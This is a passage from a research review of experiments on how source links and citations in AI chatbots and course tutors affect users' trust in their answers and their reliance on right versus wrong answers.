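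The closest reported comparison uses only answers whose random citations participants hovered over. These averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). This result does not support the claim in the abstract, but it does not refute it either. Participants chose which citations to check and probably checked those on answers they already doubted, whereas the uncited answers also included convincing ones. A fair test would compare all answers that had random citations, checked or not, to all uncited answers.

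### The same text with and without links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, recruited 4,927 people through Prolific to represent the US adult population. They showed everyone the same nine answers, so differences between questions could not affect the results. The answers were the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, for queries about public issues such as gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into one trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

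One group saw the answers with clickable links to references, and another saw the same text without links. Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12 points. A third group saw the text laid out like an ordinary search result, and the researchers told its members that AI had not written it. This group trusted the text 0.04 points more than people who knew it came from AI.

Li and Aral's main analysis treats the nine ratings from each person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. So they ran a second test, randomly reshuffling people among the groups 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce effects as large. The effect of links on trust remained significant, though its p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.03. The AI label's effect on sharing also remained significant (p = 0.02), but its effect on trust did not (p = 0.27).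 The label may have made people less willing to share the text without much reducing their trust in it.

Ding and colleagues also treat each person's ratings as independent. If a similar correction applied, the overall gain from citations would be barely significant, and the lower ratings for random citations would not be significant.

The table shows the main differences in stated trust. The last column gives each difference as a fraction of the range of possible scores.

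| Comparison | Difference in trust | Scale | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues: one citation or none | +0.37 | 1 to 10 | 4.1% |
| Ding and colleagues: five citations or none | +0.44 | 1 to 10 | 4.9% |
| Ding and colleagues: random or valid citations | −0.27 | 1 to 10 | 3.0% |
| Li and Aral: links or none | +0.09 | 1 to 7 | 1.5% |
| Li and Aral: one bad link or all valid | −0.02 (not significant) | 1 to 7 | 0.4% |
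| Li and Aral: uncertainty highlighting or none | −0.16 | 1 to 7 | 2.6% |

These effects are small. A change of 1.5% or even 5% of the scale would hardly make a student who distrusts an AI tutor trust it.

Links raised trust more among people without a college degree, people who worked outside technology and Democrats. Most undergraduates would have been in the group without a degree, but they may respond differently from adults who left education long ago. Li and Aral write in their conclusion that links also persuade people with less AI experience more, but they found no significant difference by how often people used AI.

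### Highlighting uncertain statements

Li and Aral gave another group coloured highlighting instead of links. They told participants that green marked statements for which Google had found similar content online, and orange marked statements for which it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, nearly twice as much as links raised it. Participants trusted answers with only orange highlighting 0.34 points less than answers with both colours, which they still trusted less than plain text.

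A designer who judged features by their trust ratings would therefore keep the links and remove the highlighting. That could be a mistake in a tutor, because orange highlighting marks which statement a student should check, and a link on every answer does not. However, the experiment does not show that highlighting makes people read more carefully. Participants spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer than on plain text, though they had no links to open.

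An explanation of how Google's AI search works and what its limits are had no significant effect on trust overall.

### Bad links and wrong answers

For seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral made a second version with one bad link. The link was broken in five of these versions and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the group with links saw a bad link in three of the seven answers and only valid links in the other four. A bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not significant.

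Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are broken or invented, but their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that people didn't react to one bad link in an answer. It did not compare an answer that had only bad links with the same answer with no links. The estimated effect of a link to an irrelevant page was −0.01 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to +0.12, so an irrelevant link could have cancelled the whole gain of 0.09.

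The other two answers were already wrong when Li and Aral collected them from Google, so the researchers left their links unchanged. The answer about fighting inflation included policies for fighting deflation, such as raising government spending and cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. Links significantly raised trust in this answer but not in the vaccine answer, which gave too narrow an age range for a booster.

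The inflation result is direct evidence that links can make people trust a wrong answer more. Trust rose significantly for only two other answers, about jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police. The experiment included too few answers to show whether links generally raise trust in wrong answers as much as in right ones.

### Why the experiments disagree about bad links

Ding and colleagues' participants rated answers lower when the citations were random, while Li and Aral's hardly reacted to a bad link. The fault was larger in Ding and colleagues' study, where every citation in the random group was unrelated to the answer. Li and Aral changed only one link. An unrelated web address can also look wrong as soon as someone hovers over it, but a broken link looks normal until someone clicks it. People may also look more closely at answers to their own questions than at answers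 a researcher has chosen.

None of these differences fully explains the lower ratings for random citations. A random citation looked the same as a valid one until someone hovered over it, and participants hovered over citations in only about one answer in ten. If only those answers had lost trust, each would have had to lose about 2.7 points to lower the average by 0.27. But participants rated the answers whose random citations they checked only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. They also did not give lower ratings on later questions after checking a random citation.

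The lower ratings may therefore come largely from chance differences between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw valid ones. Li and Aral's comparison is less prone to this problem because the same people rated answers with good and bad links. It is better evidence that people overlook a minor fault, but it doesn't show how they would respond to an answer with no good links.

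### How often people checked the citations

Participants in Ding and colleagues' study hovered over a citation in 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.77%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42%) did so at least once. Hovering displays only the web address and can happen by accident, so it doesn't mean the person read the source. Accidental hovers may partly explain why 58% of people with five citations hovered at least once, compared with 25% of those with one. Anyone using a mouse has to hover over a citation to open it, so 9.77% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of how often people read the sources.

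People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, which Ding and colleagues interpret as support for the theory that people monitor what they do not trust. But participants decided when to check, so they may have checked because they already doubted an answer, or they may have lost trust after seeing the address. To find out, researchers would have to ask a randomly chosen group of participants to open the links.

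Li and Aral counted clicks on the whole page, including clicks on the rating questions. People with links clicked 0.33 more times per answer than people without them and spent about six seconds longer on the page. If every extra click was on a link, people opened about one link for every three answers. The difference shrank as participants worked through the nine answers. Even on the first answer, when people with links clicked most, a bad link did not significantly lower trust.

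People describe themselves as more careful than the measured rates of opening links imply. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some but not all of the time, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods. Participants in paid experiments have little reason to check answers they will never use, and students may check more when a mark depends on it. Still, the measured rates suggest that people leave most links unopened when they have nothing at stake.

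### Later experiments and students

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in June 2025 with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to one question about caring for a houseplant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with source icons, a confidence rating, both or neither.

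Source icons alone did not significantly raise trust compared with showing neither icons nor ratings, so the experiment did not reproduce the gains in the two earlier ones. Participants could not click on the icons, so the icons could work only as a signal. Kim and colleagues had earlier found that sources made people more confident in the answers they gave. In Warren and colleagues' interviews, a 17-year-old said a link suggested that "they actually went in and did research to formulate this answer".

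The participants had great difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 on average and that of wrong answers 3.63. The physics problem was to find the acceleration of a 2-kilogram block pushed with a force of 4 newtons. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the right answer is 2 metres per second squared, but the wrong answer given was 8, the result of multiplying the two numbers.

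The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked for their trust again. Among people who had seen a confidence rating, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. After this feedback, neither icons nor confidence ratings had a significant effect on trust. Students often never learn whether a tutor's answer was right, so any reassurance from a link may last longer for them than it did here.

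Sources can help people choose better answers when only well-supported answers include them. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 paid online workers compared pairs of answers, one better than the other, and said which they trusted more. They then judged each pair again with added information about the answers' quality. For some pairs, this information was passages supporting the better answer and a statement that the worse one had no traceable source. For others, it was links for each statement or a note on what an answer had left out.

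Across all three kinds of information, the workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 judgments before the information was added and in 165 afterwards. Łajewska and Balog made sure the added information was accurate, which ordinary chatbots cannot guarantee. The workers also compared answers side by side, while a student usually sees only one. Still, the result supports having a tutor withhold links when it has no good source and tell the student why.

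These experiments recruited adults in general rather than students. The closest experiments with students vary who appears to have written a text, not whether it has links. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60 high school pupils in China to view AI-generated news and comments with or without a notice that AI had made them. Vu and colleagues varied whether programming students believed their tutor was human or AI. Links could affect students more than other adults because students learn to value citations in their own work. They could also affect students less, because many have already seen invented citations.

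### What a test of restored trust requires

Most of the people in these experiments had no particular reason to distrust the chatbot before they rated it, so their ratings show whether links raise trust, not whether they restore trust that a student has lost. To test whether links restore trust, an experiment would need to measure the same people's trust before an error, after they learn of it, and again after the tutor adds links. It would also need a comparison group that sees the same answers without links, since trust may recover without them as the tutor gives more correct answers.

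Suppose students' trust falls from 7 to 5 after an error, then rises to 6.2 among students who get links and to 5.8 among those who do not. The links account for the 0.4-point difference, which is 20% of the trust lost. Without the comparison group, a researcher would attribute the whole 1.2-point rise to the links and conclude that they restored 60%.

Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, came closest to this design. They showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, the third of which contained an error. After each answer, participants rated its reliability and their trust in the model. Each participant also got one of three remedies: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give the system feedback and control it.

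Trust fell immediately after the error and recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings did. It recovered at the same rate under all three remedies, so they may have worked equally well, or the recovery may have been due entirely to the correct answers that followed. Some participants still expressed distrust even though the model's later answers were accurate. None of the remedies was a link to a source, but the results suggest that an early mistake can affect trust in a tutor long after its answers have improved.

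How much trust seems to return also depends on the starting point used for comparison. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people rated their trust in a robot as it delivered materials. Average trust was 65.3 before the task, 76.5 after a success, 57.0 after a failure and 65.6 after the robot apologized with a sad face. The apology fully restored trust to its level before the task, but recovered only 44% of the trust lost after the failure.

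Some people may not need their trust restored. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that experiences with hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. An experiment that averaged all participants could therefore miss an effect of source links among those who had lost trust. These figures are based on recollections, and a few people lost trust during the survey itself, when they saw an example of a hallucination.

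A tutor can also regain trust by becoming more accurate, but Pareek (2024) notes that better accuracy often does not restore trust to its earlier level. People have to notice the improvement, which is difficult when they know much less than the system appears to. Links could help students notice it if they open the links and the sources support the answers.

A source that exposes a tutor's error may lower trust in the tutor. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people talk with a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either a web page, a second chatbot presented as an expert, or the original chatbot corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally.

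On a seven-point scale, people rated the original chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.59 after it corrected itself and at 4.76 after the web page corrected it. Sen and Lee measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so they cannot show how much the error reduced trust or how much self-correction restored it. The lower rating after the web page's correction may be appropriate, because a student who finds that a source contradicts the tutor has good reason to trust the tutor less.

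No published experiment appears to have made all three measurements with linked sources, whether in students or other adults. A good experiment would also include wrong answers after adding the links, so that researchers could tell whether students regained trust only in the tutor's right answers or in all of its answers.

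## Experiments that measure reliance on right and wrong answers

If students accept more answers after a designer adds links, researchers need to know which answers were wrong to tell whether the students' calibration improved. One way is to plant the errors, as in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026). People worked on three tasks with a chatbot and a search engine open beside the task page. The researchers put plausible false information into the chatbot's responses and measured how much of it influenced people's final submissions.

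Researchers can also let the chatbot make its own mistakes on questions with known answers, but they then have to mark its advice as well as the student's work. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 quiz attempts in which students consulted ChatGPT. Students followed its advice successfully in 65 attempts and unsuccessfully in another 66, which the researchers classed as "failed application", so a wrong final answer does not prove that the advice was wrong. The study did not vary whether the advice came with sources.

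An accurate tutor also makes too few errors to study easily. If it is right 95% of the time, researchers need 1,000 answers to observe 50 errors. Many experiments therefore make about half of the answers wrong, so participants use a much less accurate tutor than most students have.

### Watching people use ChatGPT

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a study of 16 people who thought aloud as they used ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person answered a general knowledge question, a health or legal question and a maths problem. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked and open its sources, but could not search the web themselves.

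Across 48 cases, participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first reply in 33 of the 34 where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. They then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT to try again. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19, partly because they had seen sources or seen ChatGPT repeat itself.

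Sources helped some people who opened them. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. One person accepted ChatGPT's figure for a puzzle about doubling grains of rice on the squares of a Go board, then learned from a source that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. But participants still agreed with a wrong answer in 4 of the 30 cases in which they checked sources.

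### The controlled experiment

The sample of sixteen people was large enough to suggest what to test but too small to measure it. In August 2024, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 US adults from Prolific, after publishing their analysis plan. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more people have been to the surface of the moon or the bottom of the Mariana Trench. For each question, they saw one prepared response from a fictional model called Theta.

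Half of Theta's answers were right, half came with an explanation, and half came with three clickable links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, in random order. The researchers told participants that Theta could be wrong, but not how often or whether any particular answer was correct. They again asked participants not to search the web.

Kim and colleagues deliberately chose 12 hard questions. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered each one correctly, so most participants probably found the wrong answer more plausible than the right one.

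ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the AI search engine Perplexity supplied the links. The researchers asked both systems to explain why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. All the links led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. Someone who opened the links under a wrong answer therefore had a reasonable chance of finding information that contradicted it.

The table gives the share of Theta's answers that participants adopted, and the difference between the adoption rates for right and wrong answers.

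| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Without links or explanations, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Adding links alone shifted this gap by 16.2 points, so that people accepted right answers more often. The increase in acceptance of right answers was not significant by itself, but the effect of links differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002).

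Links hardly changed how often people agreed with Theta. Averaged over right and wrong answers, acceptance was 72.7% without links and 70.8% with them. A researcher who counted acceptances without separating right answers from wrong ones would have concluded that the links had no effect.

Even with links, participants were still far from well calibrated. They accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, and their own answers were right only 52.6% of the time, little better than chance. In signal detection terms, links raised sensitivity from −0.33 to 0.15. The engineering students in Deutsch and Oca's study reached about 2.2, but they were judging worked solutions in a subject they had studied.

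### Explanations and links together

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6, but the difference between these effects was not significant. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted wrong answers more often when the explanations were consistent (83.3%) than when they were contradictory (69.7%). Even with contradictory explanations, most people therefore either missed the contradiction or accepted the answer anyway.

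When an answer already had an explanation, adding links changed the gap between reliance on right and wrong answers by only 7.6 points. An explanation may satisfy people enough that they look less closely at the sources, but the effect of links did not differ significantly between answers with and without explanations.

The best design depends on how often the tutor is right. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same, links without explanations would lead to more correct final answers only for a tutor that was right less than about 57% of the time. For a tutor that was right 90% of the time, people would get 74 of 100 questions right with explanations and links, and 69 with links alone. But with explanations and links, they would also accept about 7.7 of the tutor's 10 wrong answers, compared with 6.8 with links alone. A tutor also has to explain things for students to learn from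 it, so removing explanations is rarely practical.

### Confidence, time and opened links

After each question, participants rated their confidence in their own final answer from 1 to 7. When Theta gave a right answer without an explanation, links raised the average from 4.55 to 5.50. When the answer was wrong, links raised it from 4.92 to 5.43. Some of these people were confident because the sources had helped them reject Theta's answer, but most had accepted it. Confidence was highest, at 5.83, for right answers with both links and an explanation, though the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

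Participants also became less curious when answers came with links and explanations. After a right answer, 71% said they wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question if the answer was bare, 34% if it had links, and 13% if it had links and an explanation. When a wrong answer had links and an explanation, 26% wanted to ask one, so some people did sense a problem.

Participants opened at least one link in 25.8% of the responses that had links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one in all four linked responses they saw. Those 45 people account for more than half of the responses in which anyone opened a link. Participants were no more likely to open links under wrong answers than under right ones.

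When participants opened a link, they rejected 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when they opened none. They also accepted more right answers (81.7% compared with 74.8%) and spent longer on the question (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08). These comparisons do not prove that opening links caused the improvement, because participants chose when to open them and the more careful participants may have opened more.

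Participants who left the links unopened still rejected more wrong answers than participants did when there were no links (24.2% compared with 19.5%). Unopened links account for nearly half of the total drop in accepted errors, which does not fit the idea that links only reassure people. People who ignore links may differ from other participants in ways that explain some of this difference. The full web addresses were also visible, which may have helped participants judge some answers without opening the links. For example, one link for a wrong answer about whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went to space first led to a diving retailer's site.

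### When people do look at the evidence

Because people left most links unopened, the experiment provides little evidence about how well sources work once someone reads them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, where 162 US adults judged AI-generated answers about three science news articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages most relevant to each answer, and a third saw another AI's explanation of whether the answer was correct. The researchers left out articles for which a participant had not opened enough of this material.

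The three groups judged 81% to 86% of the answers correctly, and the differences were not significant. But the group with AI explanations accepted far more answers. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the published averages imply these rates:

| Evidence | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 46 seconds |
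| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 25 seconds |

The gap is about 65 points with the article or the passages, and under 40 with the explanation. People given the explanation also trusted the AI that wrote the answers more, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, versus 4.1 for those given the article. Irons and colleagues told the explaining model to justify each answer, and a model told to look for faults might have done better. Even so, the passages helped people catch most errors in less time than the full article did, which supports having tutors show students the relevant lines of a slide or textbook.

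The task was easier than most studying because an answer counted as right if it matched the article. Participants did not have to find the article or decide whether it was true. Answers that combined several parts of an article were harder to judge than simple facts, and participants judged them more accurately with the full article than with the AI explanation.

Reading the evidence worked less well for 46 physicians who used a dermatology assistant called CORA. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had each physician answer 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then see CORA's answers with the passages it cited. The physicians had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed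 23 right ones to wrong ones.

When a physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer in 76.9% of cases if at least one passage seemed to support it, and in 34.0% if none did. When the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, the physician kept the first answer in 92.0% of cases if no passage seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 34.8% (8 of 23 decisions) if at least one did.

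Trusting answers that appeared to be supported was sensible on average. Among questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the time when most did not. The strategy failed when a wrong answer came with a convincing passage. Chanda and colleagues warn that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that makes the answer correct, and their physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing. Students who know less than a dermatologist would probably find this harder to notice.

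However, the researchers did not control how well the passages supported the answers. Physicians gave their ratings after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have seen support in a passage because the answer had already persuaded them. Every answer came with citations, so the study cannot show how often physicians would have switched without them.

### Stated uncertainty and mismatched citations

A pilot study presented in Seoul in November 2025 did vary the quality of the citations. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six adults trivia questions with answers from a chatbot, half of them wrong. Each answer had a button that opened either a page supporting it or an unrelated page. Half of the answers also began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Participants could adopt or reject each answer but could not search for other answers.

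Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that expressed uncertainty and 30% of those that did not. After opening it, they adopted 58% of the answers with a matching page and 16% of those with an unrelated one. A few words of doubt may therefore be a simple way to get students to open links, at least at first, though students might stop noticing a phrase that appeared on every answer.

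The pilot does not show whether participants relied on the right answers, because Sohn and colleagues do not report adoption separately for right and wrong answers. An unrelated page is a good reason to doubt the citation, but the answer may still be right. Participants checked 64 answers that had unrelated pages and adopted about 10. If half of the 64 were right, participants rejected at least 22 right answers.

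The figures are also hard to reconcile. Participants adopted 55% of all answers linked to unrelated pages, including those they didn't check. They adopted so few after checking that they must have adopted nearly all of the unchecked ones, compared with only about 62% of unchecked answers linked to matching pages. These two rates should be similar, because participants couldn't know whether a page matched without opening it. With six participants, chance or an error in the averages could explain the difference, and the pilot is best treated as a design for a larger experiment.

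### Experiments with students learning new material

No published experiment appears to vary both the correctness of an AI tutor's answers and the quality of its sources while students learn new material. The closest experiments introduce errors but don't vary the sources. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy over no explanation. Bad explanations may therefore harm beginners more than good ones help them.

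The chatbot studies by Li and colleagues also come close to measuring reliance on right and wrong answers. In the later study, the researchers describe learners turning away from the chatbot that constantly expressed uncertainty. Any signal of doubt carries this risk if it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues outline an experiment that has not yet been run. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that only match the topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources. Pairing a wrong answer with a source that supports it would require a source that is itself wrong, such as an outdated slide. Detecting a 10-point change in the gap between how often students accept right and wrong answers would take roughly 600 independent judgments in each of the four groups being compared, whereas Chanda and colleagues' key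 comparison used groups of 23 and 25.

### How links can raise trust in bad answers and still reduce reliance on them

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when Theta gave a bare wrong answer, links raised participants' rating of how well it was justified from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale but reduced acceptance of it by 10 points. The drop in acceptance seems to conflict with experiments in which people gave higher trust ratings to answers with poor links, but a link can make an answer look better supported to most readers while helping a minority discover that it is wrong.

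Links can help people check an answer only if the sources are usable. Kim and colleagues' links led to relevant and mostly accurate pages, even when the answer was wrong. Ding and colleagues showed people random citations, and Li and Aral's experiment included broken links. These could make an answer look credible but could not help anyone check it. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might increase overreliance.

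The questions also had definite answers and only two options, so a participant who found that Theta was wrong knew the right answer. Ding and colleagues' participants asked whatever they liked, and Li and Aral used public issues such as gun control, where reading a single page may not be enough to tell whether a summary is accurate.

Finally, Kim and colleagues' participants had to commit to an answer, whereas people in the other two experiments only rated what they read. But Kim's participants were under only mild pressure to be right. The researchers told people in the think-aloud study to find the correct answer, but they asked people in the larger experiment only to answer the questions with Theta's help, and paid each of them $3.75 regardless of how well they did.

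People seem to pay little attention to what a citation contains when they don't have to give a correct answer. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes from a public website where users compare responses from two AI search systems. Users' preference for a response rose almost equally with the number of supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27). The votes measure preference, so they do not show whether anyone accepted a false claim.

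The three conditions together offer a plausible explanation of why the results differ, but nobody has tested them by changing one at a time.

### Whether the conditions hold before a deadline

A student working on an assignment has a stronger reason to be right than Kim and colleagues' participants did, because the answer affects a mark. But the student also has less time, since the experiment set no deadline and participants had nothing else to finish. Participants who opened links took about a minute longer per question, so at that rate, opening links for 20 answers would take an extra 20 minutes.

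Multiple-choice quizzes and numerical problems have definite answers, like the questions in the experiment. When the assignment is to write an essay or explain a theory, the student has to judge whether a source supports a whole line of argument, and may find nothing that directly contradicts a misleading answer.

The condition least certain to be met is that the sources are usable. If a tutor misreads a correct lecture slide but links to it, the student has the same chance to catch the error as Kim and colleagues' participants had. The student loses that chance if the link goes to the wrong slide, and audits of web search have found many links to pages that do not support the claim.

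Students can also ignore a chatbot's links and search for themselves. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot that answered three of six questions wrongly. All its answers had working links, and participants could also search the web. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. For all six questions, 82 people checked non-AI web pages, while 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether people checked. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited.

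Visiting more of these pages did not make people significantly more accurate. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions for which search results were confusing, and used the most common misleading answer as the chatbot's error. A student who looks up a popular misconception may likewise find several pages that repeat it.

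## Course tutors with linked sources in use

Students who have a course tutor for a whole term can ask it their own questions, compare its answers with what they hear in class, and stop using it if it disappoints them. Studies at several universities suggest that students tend to trust such tutors more than general chatbots. But most of the evidence is comments and ratings from small groups, and no published study of a course appears to report how often students opened the cited slide or page.

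### Trust compared with general chatbots

Two classes of Dartmouth medical students could use NeuroBot TA during their neuroscience course, one in autumn 2023 and the other in autumn 2024. Dartmouth reports that students "overwhelmingly trusted" the tutor's curated knowledge more than generally available chatbots. Of the 190 students, 143 completed a final survey and commented on their experience. More than a quarter of them mentioned trust and reliability, and nearly half considered the tutor a useful study aid.

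The figure of a quarter neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that students "overwhelmingly" trusted NeuroBot TA more than the other chatbot. The share who trusted it could be much higher, because students who wrote about exam preparation may have trusted it without saying so. Supporting the claim would require a count of the students who compared the two chatbots, and Dartmouth gives none. If only some students compared them and nearly all of those preferred NeuroBot TA, "overwhelmingly" would be accurate for that group, but readers would learn little about the rest of the class.

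A student can trust NeuroBot TA more than ChatGPT and still doubt both. The general chatbots that the first class knew in autumn 2023 were much less accurate than today's, so a course tutor might not have the same advantage now.

Students used NeuroBot TA fairly lightly, though use surged before exams. Thesen (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Teaching Assistant for Personalized Self-Directed Learning*, counts 360 conversations and 2,946 messages across both classes. That is fewer than two conversations per student, with about eight messages in each. At that rate, a typical student had few chances to notice the tutor's errors or learn which of its answers to trust.

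According to Dartmouth, students used NeuroBot TA mainly for fact-checking. If so, many of them trusted it enough to check other claims against it, which left them little reason to verify its own answers.

Medical students at Bristol made a similar comparison after using NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from documents the user uploads. Athavale, Cresswell and Huffman (2026), in *Medical Students’ Perceptions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models*, encouraged 284 second-year students to use it with six clinical examination guides between March and June 2025. Nine students later took part in the study, two in a joint interview and seven in a survey.

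The two interviewed students considered NotebookLM more reliable than ordinary chatbots, mainly because they could see and choose its sources. Among the seven surveyed, one rated it very reliable, three somewhat reliable and three neutral. Three of the seven had rarely or never used it, including one who never used AI tools, and two of these three gave neutral ratings. Of the four students with regular experience, three found it reliable.

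One interviewed student said that NotebookLM did "in a sense solve that problem of hallucinations". Despite this confidence in the tool, the same student described still checking AI answers against a textbook and lecture slides.

### What students say the sources did

*Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* describes a course tutor called Beacon. Andy Gray and Jake Hobbs of Bath Spa University tested it with 15 computing students, who each received a £10 voucher. In one sitting, the students worked through six set tasks, such as explaining an error message or rewriting a badly designed function. They had already finished the module that Beacon covers, so nobody was using it to prepare for an assessment.

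Beacon showed its source material next to each answer, so students could see it without opening a link. Thirteen of the 15 students (86.7%) agreed that "Seeing source material increased my trust in the responses". Even if the 15 had been a random sample of computing students, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

The statement is also leading because it includes both the cause and the direction of the effect. No student saw a version of Beacon without sources, and students could agree whether their trust had risen slightly or greatly. In the controlled experiments on stated trust, links raised average ratings by at most 5% of the scale, which is compatible with most people feeling some reassurance.

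Seven of the 15 students (46.7%) agreed that they would still verify important information with lecturers or course materials, six were neutral, and two disagreed. Seven is slightly less than half, although Gray and Hobbs describe the result as most students intending to verify. The visible sources may have made some students feel less need to check, or these students may never have checked much. The study did not measure how much students checked before they used Beacon.

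Several students reported inaccurate, invented or confusing answers, particularly when the stored teaching materials lacked enough context. Gray and Hobbs did not check Beacon's answers independently, so their results cannot show whether the sources raised trust in right answers, wrong ones or both.

Most students did not want to keep the tutor, despite trusting it more. Only seven said they would use Beacon again for module support, and six would recommend it. Many found it slow, and several found its replies too long. One student wrote that such a large response to a small problem might make a shy student feel further behind.

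Seshadri and colleagues quote one student who liked the timestamps to lecture recordings provided by Alan, the Toronto programming tutor, and another who was sure that Alan had the most "accurate definitions of concepts learned in this course". The researchers conclude that transparency and alignment with the course fostered trust, but their survey asked about helpfulness. The average ratings were 4.2 out of 5 for conceptual questions and 3.7 for problem-solving. A lecture slide often contains the definition a student wants but seldom the next step in that student's own program, which may explain some of the difference.

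The number of students who mention links in their comments depends on what else the tutor offers. In the biology experiment by Taneja and colleagues, 14 of the 41 people who used a text-only chatbot named its transparency, including its links to the textbook, as the best part. A second group, whose chatbot had the same links but also showed pictures from the book, mostly praised the pictures and the simple explanations, although the links were no less useful. Counts of comments, including those from Dartmouth, therefore show what came to mind first and are a poor measure of how much students trusted a tutor or why.

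### How often students open the source

Records of opened links would show how many students follow a citation rather than only notice that it exists. Alan gave answers with clickable citations and logged 2,217 queries with anonymous user codes and times. The published results cover when students asked questions and what they asked about, but not how often they opened a citation. At Bristol, students used NotebookLM through their personal Google accounts, so Athavale and colleagues had no usage records.

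Taneja and colleagues recorded how often participants followed links from an answer to the textbook, but they report only the difference between the two chatbots, not the rate for each. Participants whose chatbot displayed pictures used the links less often, by 0.38 standard deviations, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

That difference, if real, suggests that people also open links for reasons other than checking. Users of the text-only chatbot complained that they had to switch tabs to find diagrams, and the links were a quick way to reach them. Other students may open a lecture slide to revise from it or to copy its title into an essay. The number of opened links is therefore an upper limit on how often students checked a source, as the number of hovers was in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

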